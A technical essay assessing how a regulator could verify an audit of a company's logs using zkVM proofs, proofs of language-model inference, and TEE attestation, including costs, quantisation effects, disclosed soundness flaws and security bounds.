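The "zk" in zkVM is often misleading, because many deployed proofs are succinct but do not hide the witness. According to Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, modern systems like SP1 are not natively zero-knowledge and offer no privacy guarantees. The lack of privacy matters little when a blockchain uses the proofs to check public transactions quickly. But the regulator's trace would contain the company's logs, and the prover reveals values computed from the trace when it answers the verifier's queries. Succinct has developed VEIL to add zero-knowledge.

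How much the proofs leak about a model's weights depends on the system. *Sable* is not zero-knowledge, and its developers estimate that closed weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs. FlashProve, Anthropic's prototype, hides the weights, but each commitment to them can serve at most 688,127 batches, or about 16.5 million requests at 24 per batch.

### One token from an 8-billion-parameter model

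A language model with 8 billion parameters performs about 16 billion arithmetic operations to produce one token, because it multiplies each weight by a number and adds the product to a running total. In a zkVM, each operation takes at least one instruction, and fetching the numbers from memory roughly doubles the number of instructions.

Developers of zkVMs mostly measure speed on Ethereum blocks. zkSecurity's *Introducing zkvmBlast* gives the Ethereum Foundation's goal as proving 99 per cent of blocks within about 10 seconds, using about 10 kilowatts of power. That goal can't be converted into instructions per second without knowing how many instructions a block takes, so this estimate assumes a GPU that proves 10 million instructions per second. Even without the memory instructions, proving one token would take 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes. Proving an audit that read 4,096 tokens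 of logs would take 76 days, or more than a week at ten times the assumed speed.

Proof systems built for neural networks do far better, because checking a matrix multiplication takes much less work than performing it. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices *A* and *B* in the usual way takes about 69 billion multiplications. To check a claimed product *C*, a verifier can choose a random vector *r* and compare *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*. This takes about 50 million multiplications, and if *C* is wrong, the two results almost certainly differ. Several systems use a protocol called sumcheck to reduce the work similarly inside a succinct proof.

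The saving disappears if the model processes only one token, because *B* is then a single column and checking the product takes as much work as computing it. But a server can generate a whole reply as usual and prove it afterwards, passing all the tokens through the model together. Grouping requests also helps. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that FlashProve proves about 17 tokens per second when handling one request at a time and 111 when handling 24 together.

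Some pessimistic estimates do not account for this. zkLLM, a system from 2024, took 803 seconds to prove a run of a 13-billion-parameter model on 2,048 tokens. It commits to a model only once, which took 986 seconds. In principle, it could therefore prove a reply of that length in about 13 minutes after a single setup. *DiFR* (2025) repeats an extrapolation that multiplies the 803 seconds by 2,000 tokens to get 18 days, and adds another 23 days for committing to the weights.

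### Systems built for neural networks

The table compares three systems that have produced proofs for large language models, each running on one GPU. The size of zkLLM's proof comes from a survey by dcolley (2026) in *Verifiable AI Inference*, and the other figures come from *Sable* and Pogorelec. For mixture-of-experts models, in which each token uses only some of the parameters, the table gives both the total number of parameters and the number used per token.

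| System | Model | Tokens | GPU | Proving time | Proof size | Zero-knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 2,048 | A100 | 803 s | Under 200 KB | Yes |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion (16 billion per token) | 24 requests of 1,024 | H100 | 223 s | 18.78 MB per request | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32.5 billion | 4,096 | RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 s | 134.8 MiB | No |
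| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32.5 billion | 16,384 | RTX PRO 6000 | 397.5 s | 345.7 MiB | No |
| Sable | Qwen3, 30.5 billion (3.3 billion per token) | 4,096 | RTX PRO 6000 | 84.7 s | 106.2 MiB | No |

*Sable* takes about 0.69 trillionths of a second per parameter per token on the 4,096-token run of Qwen2.5. At that rate, an 8-billion-parameter model would take about 5.5 milliseconds per token, or 23 seconds for 4,096 tokens, which is roughly 300,000 times faster than the zkVM estimate. A real model of that size would probably take somewhat longer, because some of the work doesn't shrink in proportion to the model. For example, Qwen3 uses about a tenth as many parameters per token as Qwen2.5, but its proof takes nearly as long, because the prover still has to handle the commitment to all 30.5 billion weights and attention takes no less work.

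The only direct result for an 8-billion-parameter model is much slower. Proving Llama 3 with the zkPyTorch compiler took about 150 seconds per token on a single processor core. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* points out that the preprint with this figure describes no experimental setup.

Other systems have results only for much smaller models. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) measured DeepProve on three sizes of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, with 16 tokens of context and 32 processor threads. Proofs took 104 seconds for the smallest version (124 million parameters) and 526 seconds for GPT-2 Large. *NanoZK* (2026) splits the model into parts and makes a separate proof of 3.2 to 3.7 KB for each. Proving a feed-forward layer took about 6.3 seconds at the width of the smallest GPT-2, and proving attention took longer as the width grew. Jolt, a RISC-V zkVM, proves instructions by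 looking them up in large tables, and Jolt Atlas adapts this method to machine-learning operations.

All these systems use lookups because some steps in a neural network aren't sums and products. Softmax, for example, uses exponentials to turn attention scores into probabilities. For these steps, a prover can list the allowed pairs of inputs and outputs in a table and show that every pair it used appears there. Attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so the number of lookups grows with the square of the input length. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which adapts these techniques to proofs of training, found that softmax took 56 to 64 per cent of proving time for models with 1.3 to 1.5 billion parameters at 512 tokens. The linear layers and output head together took only 4 to 6 seconds.

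### Integers instead of floating point

Proof equations use whole numbers modulo a prime. Language models normally use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round after each operation. The result can therefore depend on the order of the additions. In 32-bit floating point, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216, so adding 1 twice changes nothing, but adding the two 1s together first gives 16,777,218. GPU software may choose a different order depending on how many requests it is processing. The rounding differences are tiny, but they can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, and one changed token can alter everything after it.

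Most proof systems avoid the problem by quantising the model, which means replacing its weights and intermediate values with integers. With a scale of 128, a weight of 0.37 becomes 47, which represents about 0.367. If the developers also define every rounding step exactly, the model gives the same answer on any hardware.

Integers create a different problem because arithmetic modulo a prime wraps around. Modulo 101, 60 + 60 is 19, and a dishonest prover could use this to satisfy an equation with the wrong values. For each equation, the prover must therefore also show that the numbers are too small to wrap. With *Sable*'s prime of about 2<sup>31</sup>, a sum of 2<sup>15</sup> products of 8-bit integers can reach 2<sup>29</sup>, which leaves little room for extra precision.

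Quantisation also changes the model's behaviour. *Sable*'s integer version of Qwen2.5 chose the same next token as the 16-bit original at 86.3 per cent of positions in a standard text, while an ordinary 8-bit floating-point version agreed at 95.5 per cent. The integer version's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 83.2 to 81.8 per cent. With Qwen3-32B, the integer version began 527 of 1,319 answers to maths problems in a rambling step-by-step style, against 92 for the original. FlashProve's integer model disagreed with its 16-bit original at 6.8 and 9.4 per cent of positions on two sets of text.

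More precision would improve predictions but make proofs take longer. Storing *Sable*'s queries and keys (the values that attention compares) in 12 bits instead of 8 would close 37 per cent of the gap on a standard measure of prediction quality. *Sable*'s model of proving time predicts that proofs would take 1.3 times as long for 4,096 tokens and 1.68 times as long for 16,384. By contrast, *Bits Under ZK-LLM* found that the precision of the weights affected DeepProve's speed much less than the length of the context did. Extra precision therefore probably slows proofs mainly in the attention step, where the prover already does much of its work.

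Because of these differences, a commercial provider's proof may concern a model its customers don't use. *FlashProve-Next* argues that an honest provider cannot prove a response if its floating-point model diverges from the integer one, and that each failure to produce a proof could leak information about the hidden computation. The regulator can avoid these problems by making the integer version its official auditing model. It would test that version's accuracy before committing to it, then use it in the audit.

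*FlashProve-Next* proposes checking the ordinary floating-point model by sampling parts of its computation and allowing for rounding errors. At the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation and still pass. Reducing that tolerance to a tenth would make each proof take about 6.6 times as much work. The guarantee also doesn't cover a provider who does all the computation and then slightly alters the output. These limits are reasonable if the provider is trying to save money, but not if a cloud firm wants to protect its customer from the regulator, because it would need to change only one word of the output.

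*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) also relies on sampling. Its verifier takes 12 milliseconds on a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 2.36 seconds for zkLLM. The verifier checks only a few random paths through the network per query, so the chance of catching a cheat grows with the number of queries. A single audit includes few queries.

### What the regulator could prove today

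The regulator can divide its pipeline into stages and choose a proof system for each. These estimates assume one GPU and the same zkVM speed of 10 million instructions per second, and they include time for memory access in the classifier.

| Stage | Example workload | Proving time |
|---|---|---|
| Committing to the logs | Hashing 1 GB with a dedicated circuit | 20 to 40 seconds |
| Filtering | 1 GB, at 10 instructions per byte | 17 minutes |
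| Small classifier | 1 million entries, 1,000 weights | 7 minutes |
| Language model | 1 million tokens | 2.5 hours with FlashProve, 4 to 6 with Sable |
| Thresholds and totals | 1 million labels | Seconds |

The hashing estimate uses the speed of *Sable*'s circuit for the hash function BLAKE3. Hashing with ordinary RISC-V instructions would take much longer, which is why zkVMs provide dedicated circuits for common operations. Slightly larger classifiers are also practical if there are few items to check. According to dcolley, proving one image classification by VGG-16, an older model, takes about 2.2 seconds, so 10,000 images would take about six hours.

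The company already has the logs, so it could prove the filtering stage on its own computers without showing them to the cloud firm. To keep the logs from the regulator as well, it would need a zkVM with a zero-knowledge mode. The regulator should publish the filter only after the company has committed to *h*, because if the company saw the filter first, it could edit its logs to get past it. The same applies to a small classifier, although the company would know the classifier's weights by the next audit.

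Filtering largely determines whether the language-model stage is practical. At FlashProve's speed, a billion tokens of logs would take 104 days on one H100, while a million would take about 2.5 hours. *Sable*'s estimate of 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens is about 16 dollars per million. The regulator would also have to divide the logs into pieces of at most 1,024 tokens for FlashProve or 16,384 for *Sable*, and would miss any evidence that appears only when the pieces are read together.

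By default, FlashProve proves only the most likely next token after the prompt, which is enough for the yes-or-no answer needed here. *Sable* covers a whole reply, including the rule for when to stop, and would suit an audit that had to give reasons.

The proofs for each stage must also be linked. The filter's proof should output a hash of the text it passes to the model, and the model's proof should use the same hash for its input. Otherwise, someone could substitute different text between two valid proofs. Current language-model provers require the verifier to know the prompt, as a user who sent it would. Here the prompt contains the logs, which the regulator cannot see, so the company could check the proof but the regulator could not. Until a prover accepts a hidden prompt identified only by its hash, the regulator can have proofs for the stages before and after the language model, but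 must rely on the hardware for the model itself.

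## What could make an accepted proof false?

If the company proves the filtering stage on its own computers, the prover is also the party with the most reason to cheat. A sound proof system would make this harmless, but the regulator relies on a particular implementation with particular settings, which may be unsound even if the mathematical design is sound.

### Missing constraints

A zkVM's equations have to rule out every wrong execution. If the developers leave out a necessary equation, the verifier can accept a proof of a wrong execution. Correct executions still produce valid proofs, so ordinary tests don't reveal the gap.

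RISC Zero, a competitor of SP1, had a gap of this kind. Its remainder instruction reads two input registers and writes the answer to a third, but no equation stopped a prover from using the second input in place of the first. Tkachov's *Circuit Breaker* gives the example of 7 divided by 5, where the remainder is 2, but a dishonest prover could compute the remainder of 5 divided by 5 instead and prove that the answer was 0. The flaw affected every instruction with three registers, including comparisons. If the regulator's program used a comparison to test whether a count of violations exceeded a threshold, the company could have made it compare the count with itself and report that the threshold had not been exceeded.

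*SP1 Security Update*, written by Guibas on behalf of Succinct, describes three flaws in SP1 version 3. LambdaClass and its partners found one of them in recursion, the step that combines the proofs of a program's segments into one. A flag records whether the combined proof covers the whole run, but parts of the recursion code never checked it. A prover could therefore pass off an unfinished run as a complete one. SP1 checks the program's output against the hash in the proof just before the program halts, so the prover could choose any output for a run that stopped earlier. LambdaClass' *Responsible disclosure of an exploit in Succinct's SP1 zkVM* reports that the finders generated false proofs by combining this flaw with another, a guest program that halted early. Succinct considers the early halt a mistake by the program's developer, not a flaw in SP1.

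Another flaw came from Plonky3, a library that SP1 uses. To save time, the verifier multiplies several of the prover's claims by random numbers and checks only the sum of the results. The library chose the random numbers before the prover had to commit to the claims. If the multipliers are 1 and 7, a prover who knows them can add 1 to the second claim and subtract 7 from the first without changing the sum. The remaining flaw let a prover assign a claim to the wrong table. Two audits had covered that code without catching it, according to GitLab's *SP1 has missing verifier checks and fiat-shamir observations* (2025).

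SP1 version 6 introduced a vulnerability in its recursion code, CVE-2026-40323. The verifier uses each table's row count twice, once to check the prover's commitment and once to evaluate the polynomials. The recursion code accepted a separate set of row counts for each purpose without checking that they matched. Some of these tables encode the circuit itself, so a dishonest prover might have been able to change the circuit as well as the data. Nobody has built a complete forgery, because changing one table's layout restricts the others. But OSV's *SP1 V6 Recursion Circuit Row-Count Binding Gap* (2026) warns against relying on this obstacle, which the designers did not intend.

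This gap did not affect SP1's native verifier, an ordinary program that checks proofs without recursion. In October, however, EconoTimes' *SP1 6.8.1 Closes a Rust Verifier Flaw That Could Pass Invalid Proofs* (2026) reported a similar problem in that verifier, where a proof's declared dimensions could differ from those of the data it contained. A regulator who upgraded in April and used the native verifier would still have been exposed to this second flaw for six months.

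| Flaw | Affected versions | Found by | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISC Zero: wrong input register | 2.0.0 to 2.0.2 | Christoph Hochrainer, May 2025 | 2.1.0 |
| SP1: unchecked completion flag | Before 4.0.0 | Aligned, LambdaClass and 3MI Labs; separately Succinct | 4.0.0, January 2025 |
| SP1: random numbers chosen too early | Before 4.0.0 | Lev Soukhanov and Onur Kilic | 4.0.0, January 2025 |
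| SP1: mislabelled tables | Before 4.0.0 | Succinct | 4.0.0, January 2025 |
| SP1: mismatched row counts | 6.0.0 to 6.0.2 | A bug bounty participant | 6.1.0, April 2026 |
| SP1: mismatched dimensions | 6.0.0 to 6.8.0 | Vitalis Salis, through a bug bounty | 6.8.1, October 2026 |

None of these accounts reports that anyone used a flaw to cheat, but this is weak evidence that nobody did, because a forged proof can look like any other. Scroll, an Ethereum network that repaired a verifier flaw in November 2026, could check its records and report that 748 finalizations in the vulnerable period used regular proofs. The regulator can't recheck a filter this way if it has never seen the logs.

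### What the Lean proofs of SP1 cover

A more thorough approach is to prove that only correct executions can satisfy the equations. In October 2025 Succinct and the security firm Nethermind announced that they had done this for 62 RISC-V instructions in SP1 Hypercube, the design behind version 6. They wrote the proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A typical theorem is that if a row of the trace satisfies SP1's equations, the instruction in that row did what the official RISC-V specification requires.

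*On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) examined these theorems for the Ethereum Foundation and found complete, correct proofs for 51 of the 62 instructions. Three instructions had no theorem. Six theorems about loading data from memory depended on unfinished steps, and four of those six also compared SP1 with the wrong instruction. The theorem for one comparison instruction assumed that the same value was both 0 and 1. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Lean accepted the theorem although it proved nothing about SP1. An audit assisted by a language model found the contradiction and the four wrong comparisons. The contradiction was easy to correct, and SP1's equations for that instruction turned out to be sound.

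The correct theorems also rest on assumptions. Each covers a single step and assumes that the step starts from the right state. The project did not prove that SP1 links its tables correctly or that memory returns the last value written, and both proofs would be needed to cover a whole run. One axiom (a statement that Lean accepts without proof) is that SP1's optional memory protection is off. With it on, the equations that the project studied would allow instructions that SP1 had not checked against the loaded program. The published files don't record which version of SP1 the equations came from.

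The remaining problem concerned JALR, an instruction that jumps to an address it calculates by adding two numbers. RISC-V requires the processor to round an odd result down, so 4,097 becomes 4,096. SP1 left out this step and then required the address to be a multiple of 4. The theorem for JALR assumed that the sum was a multiple of 4, which excluded the cases where SP1 was wrong. A standard set of RISC-V tests exposed the defect, which made the prover crash on some valid programs but did not allow false proofs. Succinct fixed it in version 6.1.0.

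The Lean project would not have caught CVE-2026-40323, since that flaw was in the recursion code and the theorems cover individual instructions.

### False proofs and missing proofs

The JALR defect is a completeness bug, which prevents an honest prover from proving a true statement. zkvmBlast, a testing tool from zkSecurity, looks for both completeness and soundness bugs. It runs the same program on several zkVMs and a reference simulator and reports any disagreement.

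The tool has found three completeness bugs. SP1 and another zkVM, Pico, could not prove programs that wrote a non-zero result to register 0, which RISC-V fixes at zero. Pico also had a version of the JALR defect. Four more bugs made a zkVM run a program incorrectly, for example by reading the wrong bytes from memory, but in each case a later stage either failed to prove the result or rejected it.

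zkvmBlast has found no new soundness bugs. To search for them, it corrupts one step of the prover's work and sees whether an unmodified verifier still accepts the proof. As a check on the method, zkSecurity reproduced a known flaw in RISC Zero 2.0.0, apparently the one Hochrainer found. It has tried this method on only three zkVMs so far, and it reports finding soundness bugs in Jolt and OpenVM in other work, so the clean result is only modest reassurance.

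A completeness bug can't give the regulator a false verdict, but the company would have a better excuse for a missing proof than malformed logs. It could add a log entry that makes the filter run the faulty instruction, then blame the software.

### Proven and conjectured security

Even with perfect code, a cheating prover has some chance of success, because the verifier checks only a sample of the prover's values. Designers express this chance in bits. At 100 bits, a single attempt succeeds with probability 2<sup>−100</sup>.

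Evaluating each polynomial at extra points, as the prover does before hashing, amounts to encoding it with a Reed–Solomon code. At rate 1/2 there are twice as many points as are needed to determine the polynomial. Suppose a cheat's values differ from those of every allowed polynomial in at least a fraction *δ* of places. One random query misses all the differences with probability at most 1 − *δ*, and *t* queries all miss them with probability at most

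(1 − *δ*)<sup>*t*</sup>

A larger *δ* means more security per query. But the verifier tests random combinations of many polynomials, so security also depends on bad values rarely combining into something that looks good. Mathematicians have proved this property, called a proximity gap, in a practical form for *δ* up to the Johnson radius, 1 − √*ρ* for rate *ρ*. Many projects assumed that it held almost up to capacity, 1 − *ρ*.

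| Limit on *δ* | Value at rate 1/2 | Security from 100 queries | Queries for 128 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the minimum distance (proven) | 0.25 | 41.5 bits | 309 |
| Johnson radius (proven) | 0.293 | 50 bits | 256 |
| Capacity (conjectured before November 2025) | 0.5 | 100 bits | 128 |

These figures ignore small safety margins and other sources of error. The gap between 50 and 100 bits matters because a prover can keep changing its values until the hash produces favourable queries. At a billion attempts a second, 2<sup>50</sup> attempts take 13 days, while 2<sup>100</sup> take about 40 trillion years. The proven figure is a minimum, so cheating could take many more than 2<sup>50</sup> attempts.

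In November 2025 several papers refuted the proximity gaps conjectures in their strongest form. *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures* (Crites and Stewart, 2025) disproved three versions that proof systems had relied on. The damage was limited because the unsafe settings described in *Proximity Gaps* (Mohnblatt, 2025) are close to capacity. Mohnblatt estimates that moving to the nearest settings not known to be unsafe makes proofs at most 2 to 3 per cent larger. Moving to proven settings roughly doubles proof size and checking time but hardly affects the prover.

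In autumn 2026, Brakensiek, Chen and colleagues showed how to decode Reed–Solomon codes at distances approaching capacity, and Jeronimo extended their method to proximity gaps in *Algorithmic List Decoding at Capacity and Optimal Proximity Gaps for Reed–Solomon Codes* (2026). Both results were obtained with AI assistance, according to *Reed-Solomon Codes at Capacity* (Harsha, Kumar and Saptharishi, 2026). The new theorems are consistent with the refutations because they hold for any fixed margin below capacity once the code is long enough, whereas in the counterexamples the margin shrinks as the code grows.

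These theorems don't yet justify the settings in use. Jeronimo bounds the error by *n*<sup>*C*</sup>/*q*, where *n* is the number of points, *q* is the size of the field and *C* depends on the margin. For a polynomial of degree 2<sup>24</sup> at rate 1/2, *n* is 2<sup>25</sup>. With *Sable*'s field of 2<sup>124</sup> elements, the bound is useless if *C* is 5 or more, because *n*<sup>5</sup> is 2<sup>125</sup>. Jeronimo does not claim practical constants and leaves open how large *δ* can safely be. Li, Xing and colleagues mention later improvements to the bounds in *On Proximity Gaps for One-Point Algebraic Geometric Codes* (2026).

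The size of the field also limits security below the Johnson radius, however many queries the verifier makes. The proven bound on the error there was once of order *n*<sup>2</sup>/*q*, which gives about 74 bits of security in this example. Ben-Sasson, Carmon and colleagues (2025) improved it to order *n*/*q*, or about 99 bits, in *On Proximity Gaps for Reed–Solomon Codes*. *Affine Combiners for Reed-Solomon Proximity Gaps* (2026) proposes a different way of combining polynomials, whose error is of order 1/*q*. This would recover most of the 25 bits still lost.

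Deployed systems aim for 128 bits of security, but the Ethereum Foundation's *Raising machine-checked security benchmarks to advance hash-based SNARKs through agentic collaboration* (2026) acknowledges that they fully reach it only if the conjectures hold. The foundation has opened a public contest to raise the proven figure for one set of parameters using AI agents, and Lean checks each entry. The regulator doesn't need to wait for the outcome. It produces few proofs and can tolerate large ones, so it should ask for settings whose security is proven and a sufficiently large field. The missing constraints are a greater worry, because a cheat can exploit one without having to guess anything.

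### The final wrapper

SP1 can shrink its final proof to a few hundred bytes by proving, in a system called Groth16, that the hash-based proof is valid. This wrapper adds assumptions. Groth16 needs public parameters computed from secret random numbers, and anyone who keeps those numbers can forge a proof of any statement. Projects therefore hold ceremonies in which many people each contribute a secret and then delete it. The setup is safe if at least one of them was honest, but the regulator can't check this afterwards unless it took part. Plonk, SP1's other wrapper, also relies on such a ceremony, although different circuits can share the result.

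Both wrappers use elliptic curves, which a large quantum computer could break. An attacker could then forge the wrapper, so the stronger hash-based proof inside would offer no protection. Old Groth16 proofs would still hide their witnesses, but a proof that first appeared after such a computer existed could not be trusted. Baird (2026) reports in *Solana, Ethereum and other major blockchains advance post-quantum roadmaps* that blockchain developers are already planning to move to quantum-resistant signatures. Microsoft Research's *Magnetar brings faster, simpler, quantum-ready zero-knowledge proofs* (2026) presents a general-purpose proof system meant to resist quantum attacks.

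The regulator has little need for a tiny proof, so it could accept the hash-based one. But it would then depend on the native verifier, which had the October flaw. That flaw didn't affect Groth16 or Plonk verification, so neither choice is safer in every respect.

### The compiler, the program hash and the upgrade key

A proof covers the compiled program, but the people who review the filter read its source code. If the compiler mistranslates a line, the proof will be valid for a program that doesn't match the code they reviewed. Rebuilding the program doesn't help, because the same compiler will make the same mistake.

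Unsafe code or a flawed library can also make a proof false even when the guest program looks correct. LambdaClass' *The future of ZK is in RISC-V zkVMs* describes a valid SP1 proof that 42 is prime. The guest program's primality test was correct, but the program first wrote a 1 to the memory address where SP1 kept register 0. Succinct replied that it assumes guest programs are well-formed, though it later blocked such writes. *AI meets Cryptography 2* (Chaliasos and Pham, July 2026) reports that an AI auditor found a flaw in an OpenVM library for guest programs. The flaw let a prover forge the result of a check that many cryptographic programs use, even though OpenVM's proof system worked correctly.

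SP1's verifier relies on a verification key, which the regulator can check against its own build, and on a hash that identifies the recursion programs the verifier will accept. Succinct generates the list of accepted programs, so the regulator has to either reproduce it or trust Succinct.

Finally, users must trust whoever decides which verifier is current. Blockchain applications often send proofs to a router, a contract that forwards them to the right verifier. After Hochrainer's discovery, RISC Zero used an emergency stop to disable the vulnerable verifiers and switched its router to version 2.1. According to CERT.hr's *CVE-2025-52484*, the router's users did not need to do anything. This protected them quickly, but someone who stole the key to such a router could make it forward proofs to a verifier that accepts forgeries.

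The regulator can avoid this risk by running a fixed version of the verifier on its own computer. It then has to follow security advisories itself and decide what to do about past audits when a flaw is found. For example, a proof from March 2026 that relied on SP1 6.0.2's recursion code is no longer good evidence if the company might be dishonest. The company would have to rerun the filter in a repaired version of SP1 to replace that proof, so the regulator should require it to keep the committed logs and their salt.

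## What is gained by combining attestation with a proof?

A stolen key can defeat an attestation, and a missing equation can defeat a proof. If the regulator requires both for the same result, a cheat has to defeat both. But there are at least four ways to combine a TEE with a zkVM, and only the double check gives this protection:

- **Proved quote check.** The pipeline runs in a trust domain. A zkVM proves that somebody checked the quote correctly, and the regulator checks this proof instead of the quote.
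- **Private proving.** The cloud firm proves part of the pipeline, such as the filter, and runs the prover inside a TEE so that it can't read the logs.
- **Split pipeline.** The language model runs in a trust domain, and a zkVM proves the filtering before it and the counting after it.
- **Double check.** The same stage has to pass both an attestation check and a proof, and the two results must match.

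### Proving that somebody checked the quote

Developers mostly use proved quote checks on blockchains. Ethereum charges for every step of a computation in units called gas, and following a quote's certificates up to Intel's root key takes many steps. datachainlab's *zkDCAP* moves this work into RISC Zero's zkVM. Its guest program, *V*, reads a quote and Intel's supporting data (certificates and lists of known flaws) and applies checks based on Intel's reference code. The proof shows that

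there are a quote *q* and supporting data *c* for which *V*(*q*, *c*) = (valid, *m*, *d*)

where *m* stands for the measurements and *d* for the report data.

Suppose the cloud firm has stolen an attestation key. It writes a quote with the measurements that the regulator expects, puts its own public key in the report data and signs the result. No trust domain ran, but the signature is valid and the certificates lead to Intel, so *V* accepts the quote. The statement above is therefore true, and soundness, which only prevents proofs of false statements, does not stop the cloud firm from proving it with an unmodified prover.

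In October 2025, the researchers behind the TEE.fail attack forged a TDX quote with nonsensical measurements, and it passed Intel's standard check with the highest rating, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. They also demonstrated the attack on a test network against a blockchain verifier from Automata Network. A zkVM running the same check would have produced a valid proof that the forged quote passed.

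The proof therefore adds no evidence about the hardware. The regulator must still trust Intel, the secrecy of the processor's keys and the measured software, and it must now trust the zkVM and *V* as well. Users rely on Intel as much as before, because only Intel's signature makes the supporting data trustworthy. Phala's *Verifying TEE Onchain with RiscZero zkVM* (2024) nevertheless lists "reduced reliance on Intel" as a benefit, because anyone can host that data. Lu and Sun, in *Trustless Attestation Verification With Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, give a better reason for the design. Many customers have a service check quotes for them, and a proof lets them confirm that the service did it correctly.

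The relying party also has to finish some of the checks itself. The guest program has no trustworthy clock, so someone could give it expired data and a false date. In *zkDCAP*, the program therefore outputs the period in which all the supporting data is valid, usually about 30 days, and the relying party compares that period with the current time. Intel's service can also supply lists of flaws that are up to 12 months old, on which a vulnerable processor may still count as up to date, so the program outputs the list's number for the relying party to check that the list is recent enough. The program also outputs a hash of the root certificate, which the relying party must compare with the hash of Intel's. Without that comparison, anyone could create a root key, certify an imaginary processor and obtain a valid proof about it.

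Proving a quote check has become much faster. *Leverage Zero Knowledge in SGX Remote Attestation* reports that an early version from Phala took eight hours on a 64-core processor without a GPU. Automata Network's *Automata DCAP Attestation* reports 2 to 5 minutes with a proving service. It also reports that the proof reduces the gas needed to check an Intel quote on Ethereum from about 4 million to 300,000. Espresso Systems reports a reduction from 63 million gas to about 260,000 for attestations from Nitro, Amazon's enclave system. Automata's verifier now supports more than 20 blockchain networks and accepts proofs from three zkVMs, according to Automata Network's *Intel SGX/TDX DCAP*. The regulator, however, can check a quote on an ordinary computer at almost no cost, so it has little reason to add the proof.

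### Hiding the logs from whoever makes the proof

In private proving, the company checks an attestation that the expected prover is running in a TEE before it sends its logs. The regulator later checks the proof, which, like any other zkVM proof, establishes that some input *w* gives *P*(*w*) = (*h*, *y*).

With a proof, the regulator doesn't have to trust the TEE to check the result. A cloud firm that broke into the TEE could read the logs, but it still couldn't prove a false result. A soundness bug in the proof system could let the firm prove a false result, but it wouldn't expose the logs.

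An ordinary SP1 proof can leak parts of the witness, so the company should insist on a zero-knowledge mode as well as a TEE. Phala promises that nobody can see the witness because only the proof leaves the TEE, but that doesn't prevent a leak through the proof.

Running the prover in a TEE adds little to the proving time. In research funded by Succinct, Zhou, of Phala, ran SP1 version 4 on a confidential H200 GPU and found a total overhead of less than 20 per cent for complex programs. The overhead is proportionally larger for short programs. With a 20 per cent overhead, the estimated 17 minutes for proving the regulator's filter would rise to about 20.

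Private proving is more useful for the small classifier than for the filter, which the company can prove on its own computers. Proving the classifier requires both its weights and the logs. If the regulator wants to keep the weights secret, neither the regulator nor the company can make the proof without seeing the other's data. A prover in a TEE can receive both. The program would output a hash of the weights along with *h*, so that the regulator could check that the prover used the right weights.

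### Proofs before and after the model

A split pipeline produces three pieces of evidence, which hashes link together:

1. The filter's proof shows that there are logs with hash *h* from which the filter produces text with hash *t*.
2. The attestation states that the measured model read text with hash *t* and produced labels with hash *u*.
3. The counting proof shows that there are labels with hash *u* from which the counting program produces the verdict *y*.

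Suppose the filter selects 1,000 log entries, the model would flag 40 of them, and the regulator treats more than 10 as a violation. A cloud firm with a stolen attestation key can skip the model, write a list of 1,000 "no" labels and sign a quote containing the list's hash. The counting program then finds no flagged entries and reports no violation. The proofs for the filter and the count are both valid and all the hashes match, but the verdict is wrong. Only the hardware secures the model step, and the verdict depends on that step, so the whole audit depends on the hardware being secure.

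The proofs stop a cheat from dropping entries before the model reads them or miscounting the labels afterwards. They also mean that the regulator no longer has to trust the filter or the counting program inside the trust domain.

The main gain may be confidentiality. At about four bytes per token, 1 GB of logs is roughly 250 million tokens. If the company runs the filter itself and forwards a million tokens, 0.4 per cent of its logs enter the trust domain. A hardware leak would expose only those entries, though they are probably among the most sensitive.

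Public examples of this split are scarce. The closest is a small open-source project, *lean-tee*, which proves a policy program in SP1 and recommends a separate enclave for any data that must be hidden from the host. With this split, the model would run within an estimated few per cent of its normal speed, and most of the extra computation would come from proving the filter.

### Running the same program both ways

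Succinct offers a double check for SP1. As Succinct's *Introducing SP1-2FA* explains, one path proves the program in the usual way. On the other, a Nitro enclave runs the same program on the same input in an SP1 emulator, makes no proof and signs the output. The verifier accepts the result only if both paths give the same output. In the regulator's case, it would need evidence that

there is some input *w* for which *P*(*w*) = (*h*, *y*), and an approved enclave ran *P* and obtained (*h*, *y*).

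Running the program in an enclave as well as proving it would protect the regulator from a flaw like the one in RISC Zero's remainder instruction. The enclave would calculate the correct remainder, and the verifier would reject the proof because its result didn't match. The extra run takes much less compute than the proof because the enclave only executes the program.

The enclave's attestation is too large to check economically on Ethereum. According to Succinct's *TEE Two-Factor Authentication*, a trusted administrator checks it and adds the enclave's signing key to an approved list. Someone who can forge an SP1 proof could therefore compromise the administrator instead of breaking the enclave. The regulator could avoid relying on the administrator by checking the attestation directly.

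Private proving can also serve as a double check. Exploiting a soundness bug requires a modified prover, which would have a different measurement. If the regulator accepts a proof only with an attestation quote whose report data contains the proof's hash, a cheater has to break both the TEE and the zkVM. The program doesn't need a second run, but the same software then executes it for both checks.

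The regulator can check the filter, a small classifier and the final count with both attestation and a proof. It can't yet do this for the language model, because current provers require the verifier to know the prompt. If the verifier does know the prompt, the proof could come after the answer. Polyhedra, which develops proofs for AI models, describes a plan to run a customer's model on a confidential GPU and prove the answer after a delay or only if somebody challenges it. Until the proof arrives, anyone who acts on the answer is relying on the hardware.

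### What survives each failure

The table covers one failure at a time and assumes that the cloud firm can exploit it. It also assumes that the proofs are zero-knowledge, that the company runs the filter in the split pipeline, and that the cloud firm runs everything else. For private proving and the double check, the table covers only the stages that the regulator can prove today.

| Failure | Proved quote check | Private proving | Split pipeline | Double check |
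|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked attestation key | Integrity lost; confidentiality lost | Integrity survives; confidentiality lost | Integrity lost; filtered text and weights exposed | Integrity survives; confidentiality lost |
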